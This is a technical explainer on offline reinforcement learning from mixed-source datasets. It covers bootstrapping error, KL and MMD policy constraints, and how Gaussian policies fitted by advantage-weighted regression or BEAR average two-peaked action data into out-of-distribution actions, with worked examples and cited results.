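# Why offline reinforcement learning on mixed-source data produces out-of-distribution actions, and why policy constraints do not always prevent it

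## How offline learning goes wrong when data come from several sources

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their consequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In the offline setting, it never acts during training. The training algorithm must produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, from the dataset alone. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) names education, health care, robotics and autonomous driving as fields where live trial and error is too costly or too dangerous.

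Datasets for offline learning usually pool several sources. A hospital's records, for example, contain the decisions of many physicians. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a cooking robot that reuses the data from all its earlier skills, so that it learns to make onion and carrot soup from data on one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. A dataset is heterogeneous if it combines data from policies or people with different goals, methods or skill. Pooling widens the range of situations the data cover, but where the sources acted differently in the same situation, the learned policy can settle on an action that none of them took. This can happen even under a constraint meant to keep the policy close to the data.

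### Values and the Bellman backup

At each step the environment is in a state s, the program takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s'. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies ahead. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps ahead still counts for more than a third of its original size.

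The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is the excess of its Q-value over the policy's average in that state. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r + γ E[Q(s',a')], with a' drawn from the policy at s'.

Training turns this equation into a regression problem. The algorithm takes a recorded transition (s, a, r, s'), computes the right-hand side with its current estimate of Q, and moves Q(s,a) towards that target. Researchers call this step a Bellman backup, and they call the procedure bootstrapping because the target itself contains an estimate.

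Actor-critic methods alternate between updating two neural networks, a critic for the Q-function and an actor for the policy. Backups improve the critic, and an actor update then raises the probability of actions with high Q-values. Later backups draw the next action, a', from the updated actor.

### How an unseen action enters the backup and stays

The dataset supplies s, a, r and s' for each transition, but the actor supplies the next action a'. Nothing in the loop so far guarantees that anybody ever took that action in s'.

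The behaviour policy, π_β, is the distribution of actions, given the state, that produced the dataset. Its support at a state is the set of actions to which it gives non-negligible probability there, and an action outside that set is out-of-distribution (OOD). The critic is fitted only to recorded state-action pairs, so its Q-value for an OOD action is an extrapolation. Because the actor update favours high Q-values, it favours actions that the critic overestimates, whereas upward and downward errors might partly cancel if a' were drawn at random. In online learning, the agent tries the overestimated action, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers the estimate at the next regression. In offline learning, no new transition with that action is collected, so the estimate is not corrected in this way.

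Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into a recursion. Let ζ_k(s,a) be the total error of the Q-estimate after round k, its distance from the true optimal value. Let δ_k(s,a) be the new error of that round, the gap between the estimate and the backup target it should have matched. Then

ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_{a'} E_{s'}[ζ_{k−1}(s',a')].

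Each round therefore adds new error to a discounted copy of the worst old error at the next state. If the new error is a constant ε everywhere and the initial error is zero, the bound is ε after one round, ε(1 + γ) after two, ε(1 + γ + γ²) after three, and ε/(1−γ) in the limit. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9.6ε after ten rounds and 63ε after a hundred, and it approaches 100ε.

A small example reaches this upper bound. Every action in a state leads back to that state and earns zero reward, so all true values are zero. The dataset contains only action a. The critic fits its target for a exactly in every round, but it happens to generalise so that its value for an unseen action b is always one higher than its value for a. The actor therefore picks b, and the backup for a becomes 0.99 × (Q(a) + 1). Starting from zero, Q(a) goes to 0.99, then 1.97, then 2.94, and climbs to 99, while Q(b) climbs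 to 100. The regression loss on the dataset is zero throughout, so monitoring that loss alone would not reveal the problem.

Kumar and colleagues observed the same pattern at full scale. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on a fixed set of expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative, while the Q-values were so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2019) compares runs on 10,000 and 100,000 expert samples. None succeeded, and in some the Q-values diverged. Performance worsened as training went on, as it does with overfitting, but ten times the data should have reduced overfitting and did not help here. Additional expert data still contain no information about actions the expert never took.

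In the same work, the unconstrained algorithm often did well on data from a uniformly random policy, even though random behavior is far worse to imitate. This supports the diagnosis, because every action is in the support of such data. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) makes the same point about current methods, stating that errors on weakly supported actions compound even with powerful networks. It cites the 2019 and 2020 work for this, so the statement is a sign of settled opinion more than new evidence.

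Besides damaging the critic during training, OOD actions do harm at test time, when the finished policy executes them. An OOD action may be bad in itself, and it may also lead to states that the dataset does not cover, where the policy's next choices are unreliable too. Levine and colleagues cite a known result from imitation learning on how quickly such errors compound. If a policy errs with probability ε on the states in its training data, the number of mistakes it makes over H steps can grow with H²ε, compared with Hε if it could also train on the states it reaches itself. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

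An offline method can query out-of-distribution (OOD) actions during training or execute them at test time, and much of the confusion about mixed data comes from treating these as one problem. Advantage-weighted regression imitates the actions in the dataset with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage. Kumar's statement that such a method trains only on dataset actions and "hence avoids OOD actions completely" holds for training, but at test time the action comes from the fitted distribution. Where this distribution puts its probability depends on the policy class, the family of distributions that the network can represent, such as one Gaussian per state. A policy can therefore execute actions that no source took, even if no such action ever entered a backup. Conversely, a filter that allows only familiar actions at test time does not repair a critic that already ranks those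 actions wrongly.

### When pooled sources conflict

Suppose the dataset pools several sources, and source i acts by its own policy π_i. The behaviour policy of the pool is then a mixture:

π_β(a|s) = Σ_i p(i|s) π_i(a|s).

The weight p(i|s) is the probability that a transition recorded at state s came from source i. It depends on the state. If source i contributed a share w_i of all transitions and spends a fraction d_i(s) of its steps in s, Bayes' rule gives

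p(i|s) = w_i d_i(s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s).

Sources conflict at a state s only when at least two of them have non-negligible weight there and their policies differ. If only one source visits s, its weight is 1 and the sum reduces to that source's policy, so pooling changes nothing at s. Sources can therefore behave very differently across a dataset without conflicting, provided they visit different states. Pooling also changes nothing when the state reveals the source, for instance because it includes a label for the operator or the goal.

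Sources can also overlap partially in the states they visit. Suppose two sources contribute equally to a dataset, and one spends 2% of its steps in state s while the other spends 0.02%. The first source then has weight 0.99 at s, so the mixture's policy there is nearly identical to the first source's. If an expert accounts for only 1% of the visits to a state and always takes an action that no other source takes, that action has probability 0.01 in the pooled data. With a support threshold of 0.05, the expert's action would count as OOD even though it appears in the data.

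When states are continuous, as joint angles are, a dataset almost never contains exactly the same state twice. Two sources therefore overlap where their states are close enough that the network gives similar outputs for them, which depends partly on the network as well as on the data. If the sources take different actions in neighbouring states, fitting both exactly would require the network's output to change sharply over a short distance. When the output changes smoothly, training often produces a blend of the two actions instead.

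A single controller can also act as a mixture if it depends on something that the recorded state omits. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark collection, contains maze data from a controller that follows waypoints towards a randomly chosen goal. The state does not include the waypoints. At the same junction, the controller turns left on some runs and right on others, and the index i in the formula stands for the hidden goal.

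*Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "heterogeneous" in another sense, to describe sources whose environments respond differently to the same action. This sense calls for a different formula, which mixes the next-state probabilities, P(s'|s,a), with fixed weights. The conflicting actions discussed here can arise even when all the data come from the same environment.

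### Different tasks, different solutions, different skill

D4RL supplies many of the standard examples of mixed data. It pairs simulated tasks with fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, and researchers run the finished policy in the simulator to measure its return. The tasks include running with simulated legged bodies, steering a ball or a four-legged robot through mazes, manipulating objects with a robotic hand, working in a kitchen and driving in traffic. To make results comparable across tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale each return to a normalised score:

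100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. *Minari* regenerates the D4RL tasks on maintained simulator software because the original datasets depend on versions that nobody updates any more. The new data are not bit-identical to the old, and one of the maze families now uses different reference returns, so scores from 2020 and 2026 under similar names are not always comparable.

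Data from different sources may have been collected for different tasks. To reuse such data, a practitioner keeps the transitions and recomputes every reward for the task of interest, which is called relabelling. In some of D4RL's maze datasets, a robot walks from random starting points to random goals, while the test uses one particular goal. Trajectories therefore cross at junctions and leave in different directions. This variety is useful because an algorithm can combine a path from A to B with another from B to C to form a route from A to C that no run in the dataset contains, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. Relabelled rewards can also resolve the conflict between directions at a junction, because only some exits lead to the test goal and an accurate Q-function ranks those higher.

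Different solutions to the same task are harder to handle by weighting actions by their advantage. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left, others on the right, and both groups arrive equally fast. The distribution of actions in front of the obstacle then has two modes, or peaks, with equal advantage. Weighting leaves both peaks unchanged because the rewards give no reason to prefer either. However, an average of the two actions may be worse than both.

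Finally, sources may share a task and a method but differ in skill. D4RL's "medium-expert" datasets combine equal amounts of data from an expert and from a weaker source, usually a partly trained policy. An accurate Q-function can again separate good actions from poor ones here. The states the sources visit may also overlap less as an episode goes on, because a skilled runner soon reaches speeds and postures that a clumsy one never does. The state is then enough to identify the source.

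Fu and colleagues expected methods that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy to struggle when part of the data is poor. Except on Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the algorithms they tested did about as well on medium-expert data as on medium data alone, although half of the medium-expert data came from an expert. They list mixtures among the conditions that were hard for every algorithm they tried. However, they measured returns, which do not show whether a policy took actions outside the data or copied the weaker half. The locomotion baselines that Younis and colleagues published in November 2026 cover three skill levels in separate datasets, so they do not test mixtures of those levels.

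Real datasets often combine data from several sources. Kumar mentions shared robot data and recorded StarCraft games, in which many users and machines that behave differently contribute to one dataset. In 2019, he thought it was unclear how best to learn from an arbitrary mixture.

### Measuring and limiting the distance from the data

Because OOD actions cause the problem, one remedy is to limit how far the learned policy π can move from the behaviour policy. Policy-constraint methods do this by adding a constraint or penalty to the actor update, and they differ mainly in how they measure that distance.

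The commonest measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions p and q over actions,

D_KL(p || q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a)/q(a) ).

The KL divergence D_KL(p || q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. The weight p(a) makes it asymmetric, because a mismatch counts only where p has mass. Forward KL, D_KL(target || learned policy), penalises the learned policy for missing places where the target has mass. Reverse KL, D_KL(learned policy || target), penalises it for putting mass where the target has little.

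A small case shows how much the order matters. Let the data contain three actions, left, middle and right, with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Compare a policy centred on the middle with one that commits to the left:

| Learned policy (left, middle, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centred: 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.68 |
| Committed: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the policy that chooses an action the sources almost never took 60% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the committed one. Both would be zero for a policy that copied the data exactly, so the direction matters only when something prevents an exact copy, such as a restricted policy class or training to maximize the Q-function. Both directions are in use. Levine and colleagues write the explicit KL penalty as an expectation over the learned policy's own actions, which makes it reverse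 KL, while advantage-weighted regression uses forward KL to fit its policy to a reweighted version of the data.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids densities altogether and works from samples. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar actions and a low value to dissimilar ones. With actions x drawn from the policy and y from the data,

MMD² = average k(x,x') − 2 × average k(x,y) + average k(y,y').

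The distance increases with similarity within each group and decreases with similarity across the groups. Kumar and colleagues used this distance in their algorithm BEAR, arguing that with only a few samples it depends more on whether two distributions cover the same region than on how they divide their probability within that region.

This is the difference between a distribution constraint, which requires the policy to match the probabilities in the data, and a support constraint, which requires only that π(a|s) be zero wherever π_β(a|s) falls below a threshold ε and leaves the policy free to choose among the remaining actions. Suppose the behaviour policy chose uniformly among ten actions, one of which is best. A policy that always takes the best action has a reverse KL of ln 10, about 2.3, from the data. A support constraint allows this policy, but a tight KL limit rules it out and forces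 the policy to keep acting largely at random. Kumar gives a more extreme example, a line of states in which the behaviour policy takes the wrong direction with probability 0.9. If a policy matches those probabilities, its chance of reaching the goal tends to zero as the line grows (five correct moves in a row have a probability of one in 100,000), while a support constraint still permits the optimal policy.

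Looser constraints come at a price, and Kumar and colleagues give a bound that makes it explicit. Let Π be the set of policies that the constraint allows. In the limit of many rounds, the expected loss in value against the optimal policy is at most

γ/(1−γ)² × [ C(Π) × (average over the data of the worst fresh error any policy in Π can meet) + ((1−γ)/γ) × α(Π) ].

C(Π) measures how far policies in the allowed set Π can stray from the states in the data. It equals 1, its smallest value, when the data came from a single policy and Π contains only that policy, and it can be infinite when the allowed policies reach states outside the data. The suboptimality term α(Π) measures how much the restriction reduces performance even with perfect estimates, because the best policy may lie outside Π. Enlarging Π raises C and lowers α. In the paper's small grid-world experiment, unconstrained backups spread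 large errors from rarely visited squares into well-covered ones. Restricting backups to the behaviour policy stopped the spread but kept that policy's bad route, and an intermediate constraint did better than either.

For a support constraint with threshold ε, Kumar and colleagues also show that C stays finite and grows by at most a factor of 1 + γ(1−ε)/((1−γ)f). Here f is the share of the data's visits that go to the least-visited state the constrained policies can reach. Pooling data can make this factor very large. If a minority source leads into a state that accounts for 0.1% of visits, then with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 the factor is about 94,000. The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but gives no usable number for such a dataset.

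The experiments in the same work do not settle the pooled case either, because each dataset came from one policy, whether random, partly trained or near-optimal. Kumar and colleagues warn that constraints on actions can be overly conservative on mixtures of policies. A more basic difficulty is that the behaviour policy is usually unknown, so most constraint methods first fit a model of it to the data and then measure distance from that model. Levine and colleagues point out that a single Gaussian fitted to data with several modes averages across them, so it is centred on actions that no source took, and the constraint may then fail to keep the policy away from OOD actions.

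## The obstacle example, where a Gaussian policy averages two good actions

If some drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, an offline algorithm can learn the average of the two actions and hit the obstacle. This can happen even though the algorithm trains only on recorded actions and starts from a constraint that forbids unrecorded ones. Advantage-weighted regression is the clearest case because its policy update has two steps that can be examined separately. The algorithm first derives an ideal policy, which stays on the recorded actions, and then fits a network to it. The fitting step moves probability to the unrecorded actions between left and right.

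The method has two main versions, which update the policy in the same way. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which estimates advantages from the returns recorded in the data. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) introduced advantage weighted actor critic (AWAC), which replaces those returns with a Q-function learned through Bellman backups.

### The constrained optimum stays on the data

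At each state, the ideal policy maximises the expected advantage while staying within a KL distance ε of the behaviour policy:

maximise E_{a∼π}[A(s,a)] subject to D_KL(π || π_β) ≤ ε.

This is the reverse KL, so it is infinite for any policy that gives probability to an action with π_β(a|s) = 0. To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and a multiplier α to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Then set the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero:

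A(s,a) − λ[ln π(a|s) − ln π_β(a|s) + 1] − α = 0.

Solving for π gives

π*(a|s) = π_β(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The multiplier λ acts as a temperature. A tight constraint gives a large λ, which makes π* nearly copy the data, while a small λ concentrates π* on the recorded actions with the highest advantage. In principle ε determines λ, but in practice researchers set λ by hand. Peng and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, and Nair and colleagues used 0.3 for manipulation tasks and 1.0 for the standard locomotion benchmarks.

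Multiplying zero by an exponential leaves zero, so π* never takes an action that no source took. The weighting can make a rare action common, which is its purpose. With a finite dataset, drawing from π* amounts to replaying recorded actions with changed frequencies. Peng and colleagues extend the derivation to data from several policies, with π_β as the state-dependent mixture described earlier. They argue, correctly for π*, that the constraint then keeps the policy away from actions that are "vastly different from all of the policies" in the mixture.

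### Fitting a Gaussian matches only the mean and the variance

The formula for π* gives weights for recorded actions, but a controller needs a network that outputs an action in any state. AWR and AWAC therefore train a network policy π_θ to minimise the forward KL, D_KL(π* || π_θ). Researchers call this step a projection because it replaces π* with the nearest member of the policy class.

Nair and colleagues point out that either direction of the KL would serve for the projection. They chose the forward direction for a practical reason. The reverse KL requires the density of π_β, and hence a separate model of the behaviour policy, and they had found that such models fit poorly once new data arrive during later online training. The forward KL needs only samples from the dataset. Minimising it is the same as maximising

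Σ_i exp(A(s_i,a_i)/λ) ln π_θ(a_i|s_i)

over the recorded pairs, which is ordinary supervised learning with a weight on each example. Both algorithms leave out the factor Z(s), since it changes how much each state counts but not how the actions within a state compare. When Nair and colleagues estimated Z(s) and included it, success on a simulated door-opening task fell from 95% to zero.

Most implementations use a Gaussian for π_θ. Take one state and a one-dimensional action, and let m and v be the mean and variance of π*. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ²,

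D_KL(π* || π_θ) = constant + ln σ + E_{π*}[(a − μ)²]/(2σ²).

The expected square splits into v + (m − μ)², so μ = m minimises the expression whatever σ is. This leaves ln σ + v/(2σ²). Its derivative, 1/σ − v/σ³, is negative for σ² below v and positive above it, so the minimum is at σ² = v. The best Gaussian therefore has the mean and variance of π*, and no other feature of π* affects it. If π* has two narrow peaks, the resulting policy is the same as if π* had one broad hump with the same mean and variance.

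By the same argument, a Gaussian policy over several action dimensions matches the mean vector and covariance matrix of the actions in the data, or the mean vector and only the separate variances if it treats the dimensions as independent. Many implementations pass the Gaussian's output through a squashing function to keep actions within limits. The match then applies to the actions before squashing, so squashing does not help when the data has separated peaks.

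This property of the fit was known before deep offline learning. In *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, Neumann (2011) showed that reward-weighted regression, the predecessor of AWR, is a forward-KL projection, and warned that a Gaussian policy then averages over all the modes of its target. He tested this on a simulated cannon, where several combinations of launch angle and speed hit the same target. Forward-KL fitting learned more slowly than reverse-KL fitting and ended with a worse policy. Neumann's learner could fire new shots during training, which gave it a chance to correct the average that an offline learner does not have.

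The names of the two KL directions are easy to swap. An appendix to *AWAC* calls its projection "reverse" KL, although the formula there is forward KL and the main text names it correctly. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the averaging to reverse KL in a proof sketch. The order of the distributions in the formula reliably identifies the direction. AWR and AWAC put the target first, so they use forward KL.

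### A worked example with two intervals

Suppose the recorded actions at one state are uniform on [−2, −1] and [1, 2], with half the data in each interval, and all have the same advantage. The weights are then equal, so π* is the data distribution. Its mean is 0, so its variance is the average of a², which is 7/3, and its standard deviation is about 1.53.

The fitted Gaussian has its highest density at 0, in the middle of the gap. About 49% of its samples fall between −1 and 1, and another 19% fall below −2 or above 2. So about 68% of the samples are OOD, even though every training example was a recorded action and no other Gaussian fits the data better.

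This policy is good by the measure the algorithm minimises, with a forward KL from the data of about 1.1. A Gaussian fitted only to the right-hand interval, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.29, has a forward KL of about 26.5 because it gives almost no probability to the left half of the data.

Unequal advantages move the mean toward the better actions, but slowly. If the right-hand interval holds a share p of the weight under π*, the mean is 1.5(2p − 1) and the variance is 1/12 + 9p(1 − p). The mean reaches the edge of the support at 1 only when p is at least 5/6, which means the right-hand actions have at least five times the total weight of the left-hand ones. If both sides have equally many recorded actions, the weights per action must also differ by at least a factor of five, so the advantage gap must be at least λ ln 5, or about 1.61λ.

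| Share p on the right | Advantage gap at equal counts | Mean | Standard deviation | Samples outside the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 67.8% |
| 0.70 | 0.85λ | 0.60 | 1.40 | 67.6% |
| 5/6 | 1.61λ | 1.00 | 1.15 | 65.6% |
| 0.90 | 2.20λ | 1.20 | 0.95 | 60.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.60λ | 1.47 | 0.42 | 23.0% |
| 1.00 | no finite gap | 1.50 | 0.29 | 8.3% |

At p = 0.9, about 60% of the samples are still outside the support. The last row shows a Gaussian fitted to the right-hand interval alone, where 8% of the samples fall outside only because a bell curve doesn't match a flat block. The rest of the error at p = 0.9 comes from the tenth of the weight on the left-hand interval. Those actions lie three units from the right-hand ones on average and contribute 0.81 of the total variance of 0.89, which keeps the Gaussian wide even though most of the weight is on the right.

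The required gap grows when the better side is also the rarer one. If that side supplies only 9% of the recorded actions, each of them needs about 51 times the weight of an action on the other side before the mean enters the support, which takes a gap of 3.9λ. In AWR, Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20 to keep the gradients from exploding, which raises the required gap further. Once the rare side's weight reaches the cap, the mean can shift further only as the common side's weight falls. That weight falls slowly because AWR measures advantage from the average return of the data at that state, which is close to the common side's return. The gap needed in this example rises to about 10.3λ.

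### Executing the mean and drawing a sample

A controller with a Gaussian policy can either sample an action or always execute the mean, as is common after training. In the balanced case, the mean is the worse option. It is always 0, so the controller hits the obstacle on every attempt, while about a third of the samples land on one side or the other. Once p exceeds 5/6, the mean becomes the better option. At p = 0.9 it is 1.2, a recorded action, while most of the samples are OOD. When the advantages favour one side, an evaluation that executes the mean can therefore make a policy look safe even though most of its samples are bad.

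*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) draws the same distinction between training losses. A deterministic policy trained with a squared-error penalty outputs a single action midway between two modes, while a stochastic policy trained with a forward-KL penalty covers both modes and draws OOD actions with large probability. The squared-error penalty leads to the same average as the Gaussian's mean because a distribution's mean minimizes the expected squared distance to its samples.

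The policy's samples also matter during training, at least in AWAC. Peng and colleagues describe AWR as less susceptible to OOD actions because its policy always trains on observed actions, and its value function also learns from the recorded data. AWAC has the same policy update, but its Bellman backups sample the next action a' from the current policy. If that policy is a Gaussian spread over two modes, many of these samples lie in the gap between them, where the critic has no data. Kumar's statement that advantage-weighted methods avoid OOD actions during training therefore holds for AWR but not for AWAC.

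### How widely the argument applies

*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the argument to two other widely used algorithms, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). TD3+BC adds a squared-error imitation term to an actor-critic method. IQL learns its values without querying unseen actions, then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression. The paper treats the policy updates of TD3+BC, AWAC and IQL as forward-KL projections onto single-peaked policies, and calls the result "action-averaging". *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (2023) also warns that forward-KL extraction tends to produce out-of-support actions when the policy is Gaussian.

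Whether this averaging happens depends on the dataset, and the data in the original experiments made it unlikely. In the offline tests of AWR, each dataset came from one trained policy. Nair and colleagues combined 25 human demonstrations per hand-manipulation task with 500 trajectories from a policy trained to imitate those demonstrations, so the larger source was an imitation of the smaller one. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the leading offline methods and got their best results from advantage-weighted regression, across datasets ranging from random to expert quality. Good benchmark results are compatible with the proof, because a mean and variance describe a distribution with one peak fairly well.

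Wang and colleagues restate the averaging problem in 2026 and add that the mismatch "is not universal". They propose a check that needs only the dataset. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the recorded actions, then compares the average log-likelihood of the data under the whole mixture with that under its heaviest component alone. If the actions have one peak, the two can be close. For the two-interval data they differ by about 26, which indicates that a single Gaussian would have to either average the actions or drop half of them. But the check does not use rewards, so it cannot show whether weighting by advantage would have removed one of the peaks.

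### The toy navigation task

*LAPO* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) turns the obstacle example into an experiment. An agent has to reach a goal behind an obstacle, and the demonstrations include paths around both sides. At the initial state, the agent chooses a single number. Actions between −1.5 and −0.5 go left and earn +1, actions between 0.5 and 1.5 go right and earn +10, and all other actions earn 0. Only 9% of the recorded actions earn the high reward, according to the paper's appendix.

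Chen and colleagues trained AWAC with a single Gaussian and with a Gaussian mixture. They also trained PLAS, which imitates the data with a generative model and then searches that model's latent space for high-value actions, and their own method, LAPO, which does the same after weighting the data by advantage. They measured PLAS and LAPO both with the search and with the generative model alone. Each return is an average over 1,000 sampled actions.

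| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| AWAC, single Gaussian | 2.43 |
| AWAC, Gaussian mixture | 4.39 |
| PLAS, generative model alone | 1.03 |
| PLAS, full method | 1.00 |
| LAPO, generative model alone | 4.24 |
| LAPO, full method | 10.00 |

Two failures keep these returns below 10. The policy can average the modes, which produces actions in the gap between them, or it can follow the more common mode even though that mode is worse, which produces only actions that the sources took.

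The histogram of the single Gaussian's samples shows the averaging, since it covers the gap as well as both sides. An earlier version of the paper states that most of these actions are out-of-distribution and fail the task. The moment-matching result provides a rough check. The return of 4.39 implies that between 38% and 44% of the mixture's samples went to the right. If π* splits its weight in that proportion and spreads it evenly over the two intervals, the matching Gaussian has a return between 2.2 and 2.4 and puts about 52% of its samples outside both intervals. The measured return of 2.43 is close to this prediction, so the averaging is enough to explain the difference between the two versions of AWAC.

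PLAS shows that a policy can stay on the data and still choose poorly among the recorded actions. Its return of 1.00 is what a policy earns by always going left. Such a policy takes no OOD actions and satisfies any reasonable support constraint, yet it earns less than half as much as the Gaussian that often hits the obstacle. It also earns less than a perfect copy of the dataset, which would earn 1.81 if the other 91% of the recorded actions all went left. About 4% of the actions PLAS's generative model produced were high-return ones, but the search did not settle on them.

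The AWAC mixture removes most of the averaging, since it can place one component on each side, but it still goes left more often than right. This split depends on the temperature λ. The rewards on the two sides differ by 9, and if the critic estimated that gap correctly, the split corresponds to a λ between 4 and 5 on the same scale. With λ = 1, the right-hand side would have received more than 99% of the weight, and even the single Gaussian would have stayed mostly within the right-hand interval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity in their appendix and cite the mixture's result as an example of a λ that is too large. They add that a λ that is too small produces very large weights and disrupts training, so λ must be tuned for each task. The table therefore compares the methods at particular settings and does not show the best return AWAC could reach.

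LAPO avoids this tuning with two fixed weights, 0.9 for actions with positive advantage and 0.1 for the rest. When 9% of the actions in the data are good, these weights raise their share to 47%. In the appendix, 45% of the actions from LAPO's generative model were high-return. (That share would by itself give a return of 4.5, slightly more than the 4.24 in the table, so the two figures probably come from different samples.) The weighting brings the generative model to a roughly even split between good actions and the rest, and LAPO then searches for the high-value ones.

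Lowering the temperature λ helps in this task only because one side is much better. When both sides are equally good, as in the driver example, a Gaussian averages them at any λ. Avoiding this requires a policy class that can represent both peaks or a projection that selects one of them, such as the reverse KL.

Weighting also depends on the quality of the advantage estimates, and pooled data can bias AWR's weights. The return after an action depends on which source acted next, and AWR exponentiates each recorded return separately, although the derivation calls for the exponential of the average. Suppose one action has an advantage of +1 when an expert continues and −1 when a novice does, equally often, while another always has an advantage of 0. Both average 0, but at λ = 0.5 the first gets an average weight of 3.8 and the second gets 1. Peng and colleagues note this bias and report that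 the estimator worked well in their experiments.

Even LAPO can choose the wrong actions when good ones are scarce. In *A2PO*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on a task with a single jump of up to ten units in either direction. Two landing points earned different rewards, and most jumps in the dataset failed. LAPO performed poorly, and its generative model reproduced bad actions instead of favouring either of the rewarded ones. They designed the task to motivate a competing method, so it shows that advantage weighting can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

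## Kernel distance (MMD) constraints on two-peaked data

In the obstacle example, the Gaussian averages the two sides because it is fitted to cover every recorded action. A support constraint would let the policy use only one side. Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR to impose such a constraint through the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This can work when the data have one peak per state. With two peaks, MMD with a kernel as wide as BEAR's mostly compares the policy's average action with the data's, so the policy that best satisfies the constraint may choose actions between the peaks.

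### How BEAR applies the constraint

For each state in a training batch, BEAR draws n actions x from the policy and m actions y that stand for the data. It then replaces the averages in the MMD formula with averages over these samples:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(x_i,x_j) − (2/nm) Σ k(x_i,y_j) + (1/m²) Σ k(y_i,y_j).

The actor maximises the Q-value while keeping the MMD, averaged over states, below a threshold of 0.05. To enforce this limit, the actor maximises Q − α(MMD − 0.05), where α is a Lagrange multiplier that training raises while the MMD is above the threshold and lowers otherwise. Kumar and colleagues cap the logarithm of α at 10, so α can reach about 22,000. When α is that large, the actor mainly minimises the MMD.

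BEAR also uses the policy's samples in its Bellman backups, where bootstrapping error arises. It draws several actions at the next state and backs up the highest value among them. At test time, it again draws several actions and executes the one with the highest Q-value. If some samples fall in a gap between two peaks, taking the maximum favours those that the critic overestimates.

With continuous states, the dataset usually holds only one action per state, so BEAR fits a squashed Gaussian to the data and draws the samples y from it. If the data have two peaks, this model averages them before the MMD is computed. The calculations below instead draw y from the true data distribution, which is more favourable to BEAR.

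### Why BEAR uses few samples

With unlimited samples and a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is therefore a distribution constraint, and the argument for treating it as a support constraint depends on using few samples. In a simulation with up to about ten samples, Kumar and colleagues measured the MMD between a Gaussian and itself, and between the Gaussian and a uniform distribution over its central range. The uniform distribution often had a slightly lower MMD, and widening it raised the MMD.

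The ablations, which change one component at a time, were consistent with this argument. On data from a partly trained policy, four samples gave somewhat better returns than ten. Replacing the MMD with a KL divergence worked well on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot, returns collapsed and the Q-values tended to diverge. Even after extensive tuning, the KL version performed worse than the MMD version on those two robots.

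Each dataset came from a single policy, so these tests did not include two-peaked data. The paper warns that constraints can be over-conservative on mixtures, which is a different problem from allowing out-of-distribution actions.

### A wide kernel compares average actions

Take a one-dimensional action and the Gaussian kernel

k(x,y) = exp(−(x−y)²/(2σ²)).

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two actions can be and still count as similar. If σ is much larger than the distances between actions, then

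k(x,y) ≈ 1 − (x−y)²/(2σ²).

Let the policy have mean m_π and variance v_π, and let the data have mean m_β and variance v_β. The average squared distances are 2v_π between two policy samples, 2v_β between two data samples, and (m_π − m_β)² + v_π + v_β between a policy sample and a data sample. In the MMD formula the constants cancel, and so do the variances, leaving

MMD² ≈ (m_π − m_β)²/σ².

*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) derives this limit for any number of dimensions, and *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves the one-dimensional case.

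The limit contains no information about peaks. When the means agree, the next term is ¾(v_π − v_β)²/σ⁴, which depends only on the variances. With a very wide kernel, the distance therefore depends on the means and, more weakly, on the variances, the same two quantities that the forward-KL fit matches. A Gaussian trained only to minimise this distance on the earlier data from [−2, −1] and [1, 2] is the same averaged policy as before.

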